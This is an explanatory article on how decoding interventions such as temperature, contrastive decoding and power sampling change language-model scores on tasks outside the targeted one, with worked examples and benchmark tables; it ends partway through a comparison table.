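# Side effects of decoding interventions in language models: losses outside the targeted task and how to measure them

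## How a model's output is generated, and what counts as a side effect

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns those probabilities into an answer. A decoding intervention is any change made during generation that leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) as they are. Researchers usually design one to raise scores on a particular kind of task, such as mathematics or code. Its side effects are the changes, good or bad, that it causes on other tasks.

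In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) objected that researchers often judged a decoding strategy on a single task. They feared that some strategies thought to be better in general were better only at the task their designers had tuned them on.

### From logits to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a raw score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities. The decoding procedure selects a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits. Generation stops when the procedure selects a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

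Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only four tokens are possible. Canberra has a logit of 3, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 and Perth 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 31.2, so Canberra's probability is 20.1/31.2, or 64%. The table gives each token's chance of selection under the common settings.

| Token | Plain sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
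|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 64% | 100% | 86% | 46% | 73% | 67% |
| Sydney | 24% | 0 | 12% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| Melbourne | 9% | 0 | 2% | 17% | 0 | 9% |
| Perth | 3% | 0 | under 1% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but Wiher and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the most probable answer overall. Suppose the first token is either A (60%) or B (40%). A has three possible continuations, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and B has two, with 90% and 10%. Greedy decoding picks A and then its 40% continuation, which gives an answer with a probability of 24%, while the best answer starting with B has a probability of 36%. Beam search would find that answer because it extends several partial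 answers at once and keeps the most probable ones.

Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, that τ near 0 amounts to greedy decoding, τ = 1 is plain sampling, and higher values push all tokens towards equal probability.

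Truncation removes the least probable tokens before sampling. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the formula never gives any of them zero probability, so plain sampling occasionally draws an absurd one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In the example, Canberra and Sydney together reach only 88%, so p = 0.9 also keeps Melbourne. If Canberra alone had 95%, top-p would keep only Canberra, while top-k with k = 2 would still keep Sydney. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a very small k or p gives something close to greedy decoding, and a very large one can bring back degenerate text.

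### Where an intervention acts

A language model computes its logits by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called hidden activations. Activation steering changes these activations directly, typically by adding a fixed vector at one or more layers while the model runs. This changes the input to every later layer, and therefore the logits.

Other interventions adjust the token probabilities after the model has computed its logits. Temperature and truncation are the simplest. More elaborate methods use a second set of scores. Contrastive decoding, for example, favours tokens that are much more probable under the main model than under a weaker one. DoLa makes a similar comparison within one model, between its last layer and an earlier one. It reads hidden activations but changes only the token scores, so it belongs with these methods rather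 than with steering.

Reward-augmented decoding, which Welleck and colleagues also describe, adds a reward multiplied by β to the logits of the most likely tokens. β is an intervention strength, an adjustable number that sets how far the output moves from the baseline. If the reward were 1 for Sydney and 0 for the other cities, β = 0 would change nothing, β = 1 would make Sydney's logit equal to Canberra's, and β = 2 would make it higher.

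Some methods work on whole sequences. The survey's term for them is meta-generation, because they use an ordinary decoding procedure as a subroutine. To solve a maths problem, such a method might sample several solutions and keep the most common final answer, or have a separate scoring model choose among them. Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers is also meta-generation, and it differs from lowering the temperature. In the example with A and B, squaring the probability of each complete answer and rescaling raises the chance of starting with B from 40% to 52%. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities one token at a time, which lowers the chance of starting with B to 31%.

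The remaining interventions set the format or length of the output. Constrained decoding uses a parser to rule out, at every step, any token that would break a required structure, such as a template in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. This changes token probabilities, but it is treated separately because the required structure can affect the answer's content. For instance, a template may split a word where the model normally would not; one remedy is to back up a token and choose again. Under a definition relayed by Welleck and colleagues, a constraint is "minimally invasive" if the model can still produce every valid output it could produce without the constraint. Length interventions set a minimum or maximum length for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or switch a reasoning mode on or off.

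Who can use a method also depends on where it acts. Many whole-sequence methods need only the finished text, while the others need some access to the model's internals or to controls that the provider offers. According to the survey, commercial providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities and expose a few settings instead. When *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the available methods, ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered temperature and top-p but no more advanced decoding methods. Research on steering and on new token-level rules therefore relies heavily on models whose weights anyone can download.

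Decoding interventions differ from retraining in that they leave the model's weights unchanged. Both can aim for the same target distribution, such as one in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Reinforcement learning updates the weights until ordinary sampling comes close to that distribution, while a decoding intervention approximates it by reweighting tokens during generation. Some interventions involve training, as when developers train a small adapter model to adjust a larger model's probabilities, but the larger model's weights stay frozen. An operator can therefore apply an intervention to one request and drop it for the next, and can measure its effects by comparing the results with the unmodified model's answers to the same questions.

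### Target tasks, baselines and lost points

The target task is the task or domain that an intervention's designers want to improve. An off-target task is any other task on which the modified model is measured. The baseline is the same model run on the same questions without the intervention, with its decoding settings stated. The baseline-relative change is the score with the intervention minus the baseline score, in percentage points, so a negative number means a loss.

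Suppose an intervention meant to improve mathematics raises a model's score from 80.0% to 84.0% on a maths test and lowers it from 62.0% to 59.5% on a trivia test. The off-target drop of 2.5 points is a side effect if the intervention caused it, and an off-target gain would count as one too. If the trivia test has 1,000 questions, this drop could mean that 25 answers went from right to wrong, or that 125 did and 100 went from wrong to right. Each question whose score differs between the runs with and without the intervention is a flip.

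The hardest part of the definition to meet is that the decoding intervention must cause the change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the sensitivity of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to variations in the prompt at around 4% to 5%. If someone rewords the prompt while changing the decoding, the rewording alone could produce a "side effect" of that size. The baseline's settings matter as much. If an intervention makes the model answer Canberra 80% of the time, that is a gain of 16 points over plain sampling but a loss of 20 points compared with greedy decoding.

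A lower score also doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page for a set of hard science questions, lists the patterns that its scoring program looks for. The program matches "The correct answer is (C)" but not "The correct answer is C", which gives the same answer without the brackets. The prompt tells the model which form to use, so an intervention that makes the model follow formatting instructions less reliably can lower its score without reducing its ability to answer science questions.

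Output length can lower scores in a similar way. Shi and colleagues looked into DoLa's poor results on a chat model and found that its outputs failed to stop properly. A summary that doesn't stop when it should scores badly against a short reference, even if its opening sentences are good. Reading the outputs, or rescoring them with a less strict program, helps distinguish these cases from errors of fact or reasoning. Format failures still matter, because software that relies on the brackets will fail without them.

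### The benchmarks

Ten benchmarks recur in the studies of decoding interventions.

| Benchmark | Content | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | Correct final number |
| MATH500 | 500 competition-style maths problems | Correct final answer |
| AIME | US high-school maths competition, 15 problems per paper | Correct integer from 0 to 999 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in Python | Code that passes the tests |
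| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects | Correct option |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | Correct option |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with short answers | Match with an accepted answer |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions, multiple choice | Correct option |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | Instructions followed |
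| AlpacaEval | Open-ended user requests | Wins over a reference model's answers, as decided by a judge model |

Studies often use only the "Diamond" part of GPQA, which contains 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right.

Several of these tests no longer separate the strongest models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. They name HumanEval as an example and work through MATH500, where the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. To calculate their saturation index, they divide that one-point spread by the expected noise, 3.4 points, and take exp(−0.30²), which gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result depends on their deliberate choice to compute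 the noise as if the test had √500, or about 22, questions. With all 500, the same formula gives about 0.14, though scores of 98% and 99% leave little room for improvement whichever value is used.

Vals AI, which runs public leaderboards, has stopped testing new models on MATH500, AIME and GPQA Diamond because these benchmarks are too easy for the best systems. The best scores were 96.40% on MATH500 (Vals AI, *MATH 500*, 2026), 98.13% on AIME (Vals AI, *AIME*, 2026) and 95.45% on GPQA Diamond. Several leading models exceed 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU or MATH500 score. GSM8K, from 2021, is also too easy for the best systems. TriviaQA and OpenBookQA are older still, from 2017 and 2018. AlpacaEval compares each model with a reference model,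 so once most models beat the reference nearly every time, the win rate is little help in judging which of them is better.

Researchers who study decoding methods still use these tests, and they have decent reasons. The downloadable models whose logits and activations they can change are often small or a few generations old, and these models' scores still have plenty of room to rise or fall. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 50.00% on GPQA Diamond and 16.04% on AIME in Vals AI's tables. Familiar tests also make it possible to compare a new method with earlier ones, and most of them need no human grader.

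A saturated benchmark can still detect off-target losses, because a side-effect study compares a model with itself, not with other top models. A model that scores 97% can hardly improve, but its score can fall a long way. Having too few questions is often a bigger limitation than saturation. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version of the latest competition, has 30 problems, so the score moves by 3.3 points when one answer changes between right and wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the same change moves the score by half a point. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's AIME questions to get a steadier average.

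## Theory: why a rule that helps one task can hurt another

### One distribution, different scoring rules

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible answers to a question, and that these probabilities are accurate, so across many such questions the 40% answer is correct 40% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks that answer and scores 40%. Plain sampling scores 34% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), because it often picks an answer that is less likely to be right.

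Maths and coding studies often also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability C, pass@k is 1 − (1 − C)ᵏ. Greedy decoding is better than plain sampling on a single attempt, but it repeats the same answer every time, so its pass@4 is still 40%, while plain sampling reaches 80%.

An essay has no single correct text, and a judge scores the whole piece. O'Brien and Lewis remark in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that the most probable texts under a model tend to be short and uninteresting. Practitioners therefore usually sample for open-ended writing, whereas for reasoning problems they usually decode greedily to avoid drawing a bad token by chance.

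Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that this conflict exists even when the model's next-token probabilities match the true ones exactly, so that any remaining loss comes from decoding. For tasks with a correct answer, they count how many stretches of N tokens in the output differ from the reference. When N is the full length of the text, the output is either right or wrong. Some text then has the lowest expected loss, and a rule that has any chance of producing a text with a higher expected loss is not optimal.

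In one analysis, the goal for creative writing is text that follows the same probabilities as human language. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the decoding rule gives to a real text. Greedy decoding gives every text but one a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Plain sampling is optimal for every distribution. Any temperature other than 1 is suboptimal unless the distribution is uniform or puts all its probability on one outcome.

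However, imitating human text is only a proxy for writing well. A judge may well prefer a slightly sharpened essay to a faithful imitation of the average one, so the proof applies less directly to a benchmark like AlpacaEval than to the two goals defined in the proof.

Trauger and Tewari show that no fast rule is best for all distributions, even when only correct answers matter. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to find the best text grows exponentially with its length. In their simulations on small artificial distributions, rules that chose one token at a time missed the best output about 10% of the time, even for short sequences with sharply peaked probabilities.

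### Contrastive decoding on a reasoning step and a fact

In contrastive decoding, the main model is the "expert" and the weaker one, usually much smaller, is the "amateur". In O'Brien and Lewis's version, each token's new score is

(1 + β) · expert logit − β · amateur logit

where β is the intervention strength. Before this step, a plausibility mask removes every token whose expert probability is less than α times that of the expert's most probable token. Without the mask, an absurd token could win merely because the amateur gives it an even tinier probability than the expert does. O'Brien and Lewis mostly use β = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

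Exponentiating the scores gives an equivalent formula in probabilities. Apart from the mask, each token's new probability is proportional to

p_e · (p_e / p_a)^β

where p_e is the expert's probability and p_a the amateur's. At β = 0 this is the expert's own distribution, which is the baseline. As β grows, the ratio between the two models matters more and the expert's own probability matters less.

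The table applies β = 0.5 to two invented cases. In the first, the model is partway through a maths problem, and the most probable next token is just copied from the question. In the second, the model is answering a factual question, and the most probable token is the correct and obvious answer. The amateur's probabilities are the same in both cases.

| Case | Token | Amateur | Expert | After contrastive decoding |
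|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | Copies the question | 60% | 45% | 32% |
| | Correct step | 10% | 35% | 54% |
| | Other | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Factual question | Correct, obvious answer | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| | Wrong answer | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| | Other | 30% | 20% | 14% |

In both cases the rule switches the choice to the token whose probability rose most from the small model to the large one. That token is correct in the maths problem and wrong in the factual question. The probabilities alone don't show whether the increase reflects a skill the larger model has learned or a tempting mistake.

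The choice changes in the reasoning step once β passes about 0.16, and in the factual question once β passes about 0.40. A β of 0.25 would therefore have corrected the maths without changing the factual answer. Researchers who choose β only by its maths score may set it high enough to change factual answers too.

The mask doesn't help at its usual setting, because every token in the table is well above the 10% threshold. An α of 0.7 would remove the wrong fact and keep the correct reasoning step. But a mask that strict keeps only the top token and those close to it in probability, which leaves little variety for open-ended writing.

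O'Brien and Lewis's findings fit this account. Contrastive decoding reduced copying from the question in maths solutions and slightly lowered scores on two tests of factual recall. They suggest that the reduced copying may be related to better reasoning, but they didn't isolate it as the cause.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more general explanation. The score above can be rewritten as

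expert logit + β · (expert logit − amateur logit)

Contrastive decoding moves each token's logit past the expert's value, in the direction from the amateur's logit to the expert's. Chang and colleagues prove that the result is exactly what a larger model would produce if each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size.

They write the rule as the expert's logit minus the amateur's logit divided by a temperature T, and they require T to be above 1. Their formula for the size of the hypothetical model is

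(expert sizeᵀ / amateur size)^(1/(T − 1))

Setting T = 1 + 1/β gives O'Brien and Lewis's rule, apart from a constant factor, and simplifies the hypothetical model's size to expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^β. O'Brien and Lewis used a 65-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, so at β = 0.5 the hypothetical model would have about 430 billion parameters.

Linear extrapolation is unreliable when the small model already gets the answer right. In the factual question above, the correct answer's probability falls from 60% in the small model to 50% in the large one, while the wrong answer's rises from 10% to 30%. Extrapolation continues both trends until the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. In a real model larger than both, the wrong answer's rise would probably level off.

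Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees, and even a tiny model ranks "bees" highly. Only the expert also gives some probability to "invertebrates". Contrastive decoding amplifies this difference between the models until "invertebrates" ranks first, although many invertebrates can't fly and so don't fit the clues.

The theorem helps explain some earlier findings. The best T varies by task, as expected if the straight-line assumption holds better for some tasks than for others. Very small amateurs tend to work better, perhaps because they rarely know the obvious answer. The analysis also suggests that an amateur trained on different text would be a poor choice, since the rule would exaggerate differences between the training data as if they came from model size. The theorem doesn't explain why low values of T, which are outside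 the range it covers, suit some creative writing.

The proposed fix, Asymptotic Probability Decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. During training, the method collects each likely token's probability from several models of different sizes and fits an exponential curve that approaches a limit as size grows. It fine-tunes the amateur at the same time, so that the usual subtraction gives a result close to this limit. Generation takes no more computation than before, because only the expert and the adjusted amateur run.

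One of their tests supports the explanation quite directly. They compared contrastive decoding with the repair on QASC, a set of science questions, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. With the facts supplied, the repair lowered perplexity from 5.69 to 5.02. Without them, the two methods were about equal, at 7.74 for contrastive decoding and 7.77 for the repair. The repair helped when the supplied facts made the question easy, as obvious blindness would predict. However, they dropped questions whose correct answer was outside the expert's 20 most probable tokens, so the test provides little evidence about facts that the expert doesn't know.

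The repair needs a family of models of several sizes trained on similar data, and many families lack small ones. In one open-ended writing setting, 2.7% of its outputs had severe repetition, compared with 1.5% for ordinary contrastive decoding. Chang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test reasoning tasks, so it isn't known whether the repair keeps the gains in maths.

### Two ways to sharpen a distribution

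A temperature of 1/α sharpens a distribution one token at a time, by raising each next-token probability to the power α and rescaling. (This α is a sharpening exponent and has nothing to do with the mask.) Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening complete outputs instead. Their target is the power distribution, in which an output x has probability

p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

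with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

The two methods agree when the output is a single token. For longer outputs, they give different weights to each possible next token:

- Low temperature: (Σ p(output))^α
- Power distribution: Σ p(output)^α

Both sums cover every complete output that continues with that token. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities of these outputs and then sharpens the total, while the power distribution sharpens each probability before adding. Under the power distribution, a token with one highly probable continuation can therefore get more weight than a token with many moderately probable ones.

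Suppose a question has one wrong solution with probability 40% and three correct solutions with probability 20% each, and the three correct ones start with the same token. At α = 4, low temperature raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 84%, while the power distribution lowers it to 16% because 0.4⁴ is sixteen times 0.2⁴. If the 40% solution were correct and the other three wrong, low temperature would reduce accuracy from 40% to 16% and the power distribution would raise it to 84%.

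In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that the low-temperature and power distributions can be almost disjoint even for two-token outputs. In their construction, one first token has a single possible continuation, and a more probable first token has many. Suppose the two first tokens have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the more probable one has ten equally likely continuations. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks the less probable first token 6% of the time, while the power distribution picks it 98% of the time.

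Karan and Du argue that the power distribution suits reasoning, where an early token can lead a solution into a dead end. Their argument depends on probability being concentrated on the correct solutions. When a good answer can be worded in many ways, as in an essay, each wording may have so little probability that sharpening effectively removes it.

### When sharpening lowers the score

In the earlier question with answers at 40%, 30% and 30%, suppose each answer is a single output. At α = 4, the probabilities become 61%, 19% and 19%. The table shows how this changes accuracy on one attempt and pass@4. The last column again assumes that the original probabilities are accurate.

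| Score | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Average over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, plain sampling | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| One attempt, α = 4 | 61% | 19% | 36% |
| Pass@4, plain sampling | 87% | 76% | 80% |
| Pass@4, α = 4 | 98% | 58% | 74% |

Single-attempt accuracy and pass@4 both rise on questions where the model's most probable answer is correct, and both fall where its second most probable answer is correct. Averaged over many questions, single-attempt accuracy rises by 2 points and pass@4 falls by about 7, so a study that reported only single-attempt accuracy would record an improvement.

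Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the general condition. Let P be the chance that an output from the power distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones, measured under the current sharpened distribution. The rate at which P changes as α increases is

P · (1 − P) · δ

Slightly more sharpening helps on a task if correct outputs have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones, and hurts if they have a lower one. The effect is small when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

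The sign of δ can change as α grows. Suppose two solutions lead to the correct answer, with probability 18% each, one solution leads to a wrong answer with probability 30%, and 34 other wrong answers have probability 1% each. At α = 2, accuracy rises from 36% to 41%, because sharpening removes most of the scattered errors. At α = 4, it drops to 21%, because the most probable single solution is wrong. In the limit of large α, only the most probable correct output and the most probable incorrect one matter.

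This variation also occurs within a single benchmark. Xiao and colleagues ran 20 MATH500 questions at five values of α from 1 to 16, and the best value differed between questions. The best single value for all the questions, α = 2, gave an average accuracy 13 points lower than choosing the best α for each question would have. Because the correct answers aren't known in advance, their method adjusts α using agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for correctness. Agreement will be misleading on questions where most samples make the same mistake.

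A fixed α also changes the output distribution much more for some questions than for others. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that for α close to 1, the distance between the original and sharpened distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the outputs' log-probabilities. Sharpening barely changes the distribution when outputs have similar probabilities, but the same α can put nearly all the probability on a few outputs when their probabilities are far apart. A strength tuned on long maths solutions may therefore have a very different effect on short trivia answers.

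Majority voting is another scoring rule. In the example with 34 scattered errors, the correct answer has a 36% share against 30% for its closest rival, so it would win a vote among a large number of samples. At α = 2 its share rises to 41%, but the rival's rises to 57%, so the rival wins. Yang and colleagues found this sort of reversal in practice. With eight samples per question, power sampling lowered majority-vote scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

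Raising each output's probability to a power can also favour short outputs. If every token has a probability of 90%, a particular ten-token output has a probability of 35%, and a particular hundred-token output about 0.003%. Under plain sampling, long outputs can still be likely as a group because there are so many of them, but raising each probability to a power removes much of that advantage. A short answer might do no harm on a trivia test, but it could easily lose marks on a maths problem that needs working or an essay that needs detail.

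### What the theory leaves open

Working systems may never reach the distributions that the mathematics describes. Exact power sampling requires summing over every possible output, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a position in the draft, generates a new continuation from there, and accepts or rejects it according to its probability.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that Karan and Du's algorithm and its faster successors fail to reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computing. At high α, the original algorithm behaved much like a search that accepts only more probable text. A faster method, which develops 64 partial outputs in parallel, ended with only six distinct beginnings among its outputs, and its results hardly depended on α.

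Talwar and colleagues trained adapters to imitate the real target so they could see its effects. This requires retraining, so it is a check on the theory rather than a decoding intervention. On one base model, the adapter collapsed into very short answers, as the argument about length predicts. Karan and Du had seen no such collapse. Their outputs on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. Talwar and colleagues attribute the approximate methods' avoidance of this problem to their failure to match the target.

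The evidence on pass@k is similarly split. Karan and Du found that their sampler matched the base model's pass@k on MATH500 when k was large. With the trained adapters, pass@k fell as α increased, though mild sharpening at α = 1.5 raised it above the baseline for large k. Under the pass@k formula, it can rise only if sharpening made some questions easier to solve, and at large k these must be mostly questions the model had rarely solved before. That would fit the example in which a small increase in α removed scattered errors.

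Even a perfect sampler wouldn't make the effect on a benchmark predictable. Xiao and colleagues' formula gives the direction of change for one question at one value of α, but a benchmark score combines results from hundreds of questions, and accuracy may rise on some and fall on others. Calculating δ for each question requires sampled outputs and the correct answers, and a researcher who has those could measure the change in accuracy directly. Contrastive decoding has the same problem, since its effect depends on how often the token that gains most between the two models is the right one.

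The sizes of these effects are equally hard to predict. Talwar and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters raised its MATH500 score by 2.3 points and lowered its GPQA score by 0.8 points. The GPQA loss amounts to fewer than two of the benchmark's 198 questions, so it could be due to chance.

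## What the authors of decoding methods report on tasks they did not target

Researchers who propose a decoding method test it on the tasks they want to improve, and some also report results on other tasks. These extra results measure side effects, even when the researchers present them as evidence that the method works in general.

### Contrastive decoding

In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis tested contrastive decoding on Meta's first LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The amateur model had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture and training data. Most tests used the usual β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and both contrastive decoding and the baseline chose tokens greedily. The prompt for the maths tests included eight worked examples.

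The table shows results for the 65-billion-parameter model. Several of the changes printed in the paper don't match its scores, so the last column gives differences calculated from those scores.

| Test | Content | Greedy | Contrastive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 | +5.8 |
| ASDiv | Maths word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 | +4.7 |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | 33.3 | 36.9 | +3.6 |
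| SVAMP | Maths word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 | −1.3 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 10.6 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| Bare arithmetic | Multiplication and subtraction | 58.4 | 57.6 | −0.8 |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense reasoning | 69.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 77.5 | 77.1 | −0.4 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense, multiple choice | 84.2 | 87.4 | +3.2 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge, multiple choice | 63.5 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
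| OpenBookQA | Science facts, multiple choice | 60.0 | 57.8 | −2.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 72.2 | 69.9 | −2.3 |

The two largest losses are on factual recall, but subject alone doesn't determine whether scores rise or fall. On SVAMP, a maths test, the 65B model lost 1.3 points while the three smaller models gained 3.4 to 4.2. The loss disappeared when O'Brien and Lewis sampled 20 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. This method scored 79.0 with contrastive decoding and 77.3 without it.

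The smaller models had clearer losses on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, the 7B, 13B and 30B models lost 2.7, 1.9 and 3.6 points, though they gained 3.6, 5.3 and 7.8 points on GSM8K. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the harm shrinks as the gap between expert and amateur grows. The 30B model doesn't fit that explanation well, since it had both a wider gap and a bigger loss than the 13B model.

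TriviaQA's answer key omits some correct answers, so O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method. They judged 49 of the baseline's and 46 of contrastive decoding's to be correct. Extrapolating from these counts raises the scores to about 85.8 for the baseline and 83.7 for contrastive decoding, which leaves the gap nearly unchanged. But with only 100 answers checked per method, the correction has a standard error of about two points, roughly the size of the gap.

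Another difficulty is that the factual tests, unlike the maths tests, didn't ask for written reasoning. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the reasoning from the GSM8K examples, contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement. This difference in format can't fully explain the results, though, because MMLU also lacked written reasoning and MMLU scores barely changed.

Contrastive decoding seems to have had a side effect within GSM8K as well. O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 of its problems by main cause and found that arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8 with contrastive decoding. Missing steps fell from 22 to 20, misunderstandings from 24 to 21, and repetitive, broken outputs from 4 to 3, so the total fell from 54 to 52. These counts are small, but all four models also did slightly worse on the test of bare arithmetic, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The method apparently helped models choose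 the next step but made their arithmetic a little worse.

The best strength also depended on the model. In a sweep on GSM8K, β = 1 raised the 30B model's score from 35.2 to 42.0 but lowered the 65B model's from 51.0 to 44.6. The 65B model scored highest, 57.7, at β = 0.25. The factual tests used β = 0.5, so β = 0.25 might have given slightly better maths scores with less harm to recall.

### Power sampling and plain low temperature

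Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total can't be computed. For reasoning tasks, they set α = 4 and proceed as follows:

1. The model extends the draft by a block of 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 0.25.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the draft. It keeps the text before that position, and the model rewrites the rest.
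3. The algorithm calculates the chance of accepting the new version, which is the smaller of 1 and (p(new) / p(old))⁴ × q(new → old) / q(old → new). Here p is the model's probability for a version, and q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other.
4. It accepts or rejects the new version at random with that chance. Steps 2 to 4 run ten times.
5. The surviving draft becomes the start of the next block. The process ends when the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

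If each version is equally likely to be proposed from the other, a new version that is half as probable as the old one has a 1 in 16 chance of acceptance, while a more probable one always replaces the old one. The q terms correct for low-temperature sampling, which already proposes probable text more often. Karan and Du estimate that the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500.

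They tested it on three reasoning benchmarks and on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo is both the judge and the reference model and the win rate is adjusted for length. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (baseline) | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
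| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

Lowering the temperature raised the model's score by 13.0 points on MATH500 and 19.5 on HumanEval, but reduced it by 1.76 points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval drop is a quarter of the model's wins, though only about 14 requests. Someone who chose the temperature from the three reasoning scores alone would have missed this loss.

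The loss didn't recur on the other two models, where low temperature raised AlpacaEval scores from 1.61 to 2.09 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and from 14.82 to 18.15 (Phi-3.5-mini, which is instruction-tuned). So the table doesn't support a general rule that sharpening token probabilities harms open-ended answers. Compared with plain sampling, some models evidently gain more from avoiding bad tokens than they lose from reduced variety.

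Power sampling raised all four scores on all three models. However, Karan and Du generated proposals at temperature 0.5 for AlpacaEval because it gave better scores there than the 0.25 they used for reasoning. The AlpacaEval gains therefore don't show how the 0.25 setting would affect general requests. The proposal temperature wouldn't affect the final distribution if the algorithm ran for unlimited repetitions, so its effect on the scores is consistent with the criticism that the algorithm doesn't reach its target distribution. On Phi-3.5-mini, plain low-temperature sampling scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than power sampling did (18.15 versus 17.65).

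As a side effect, reinforcement learning on maths lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3 to 13.4, a bigger drop than any that Karan and Du's decoding methods caused. Power sampling raised the score from 21.3 to 73.2.

### Reruns by other groups

Talwar and colleagues claim that power samplers work as a search for probable text. To test this, they built a much simpler search that generates 16 answers in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable drafts and replaces the others with copies of them. They compared it with Power-SMC, the faster parallel sampler, which chooses among its drafts at random according to calculated weights. The table shows changes from plain sampling.

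| Model | Power-SMC, MATH500 | Power-SMC, GPQA | Simple search, MATH500 | Simple search, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +31.6 | +3.3 | +31.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.8 | −0.1 | +3.8 | −3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +7.7 | −1.1 | +6.7 | −2.6 |

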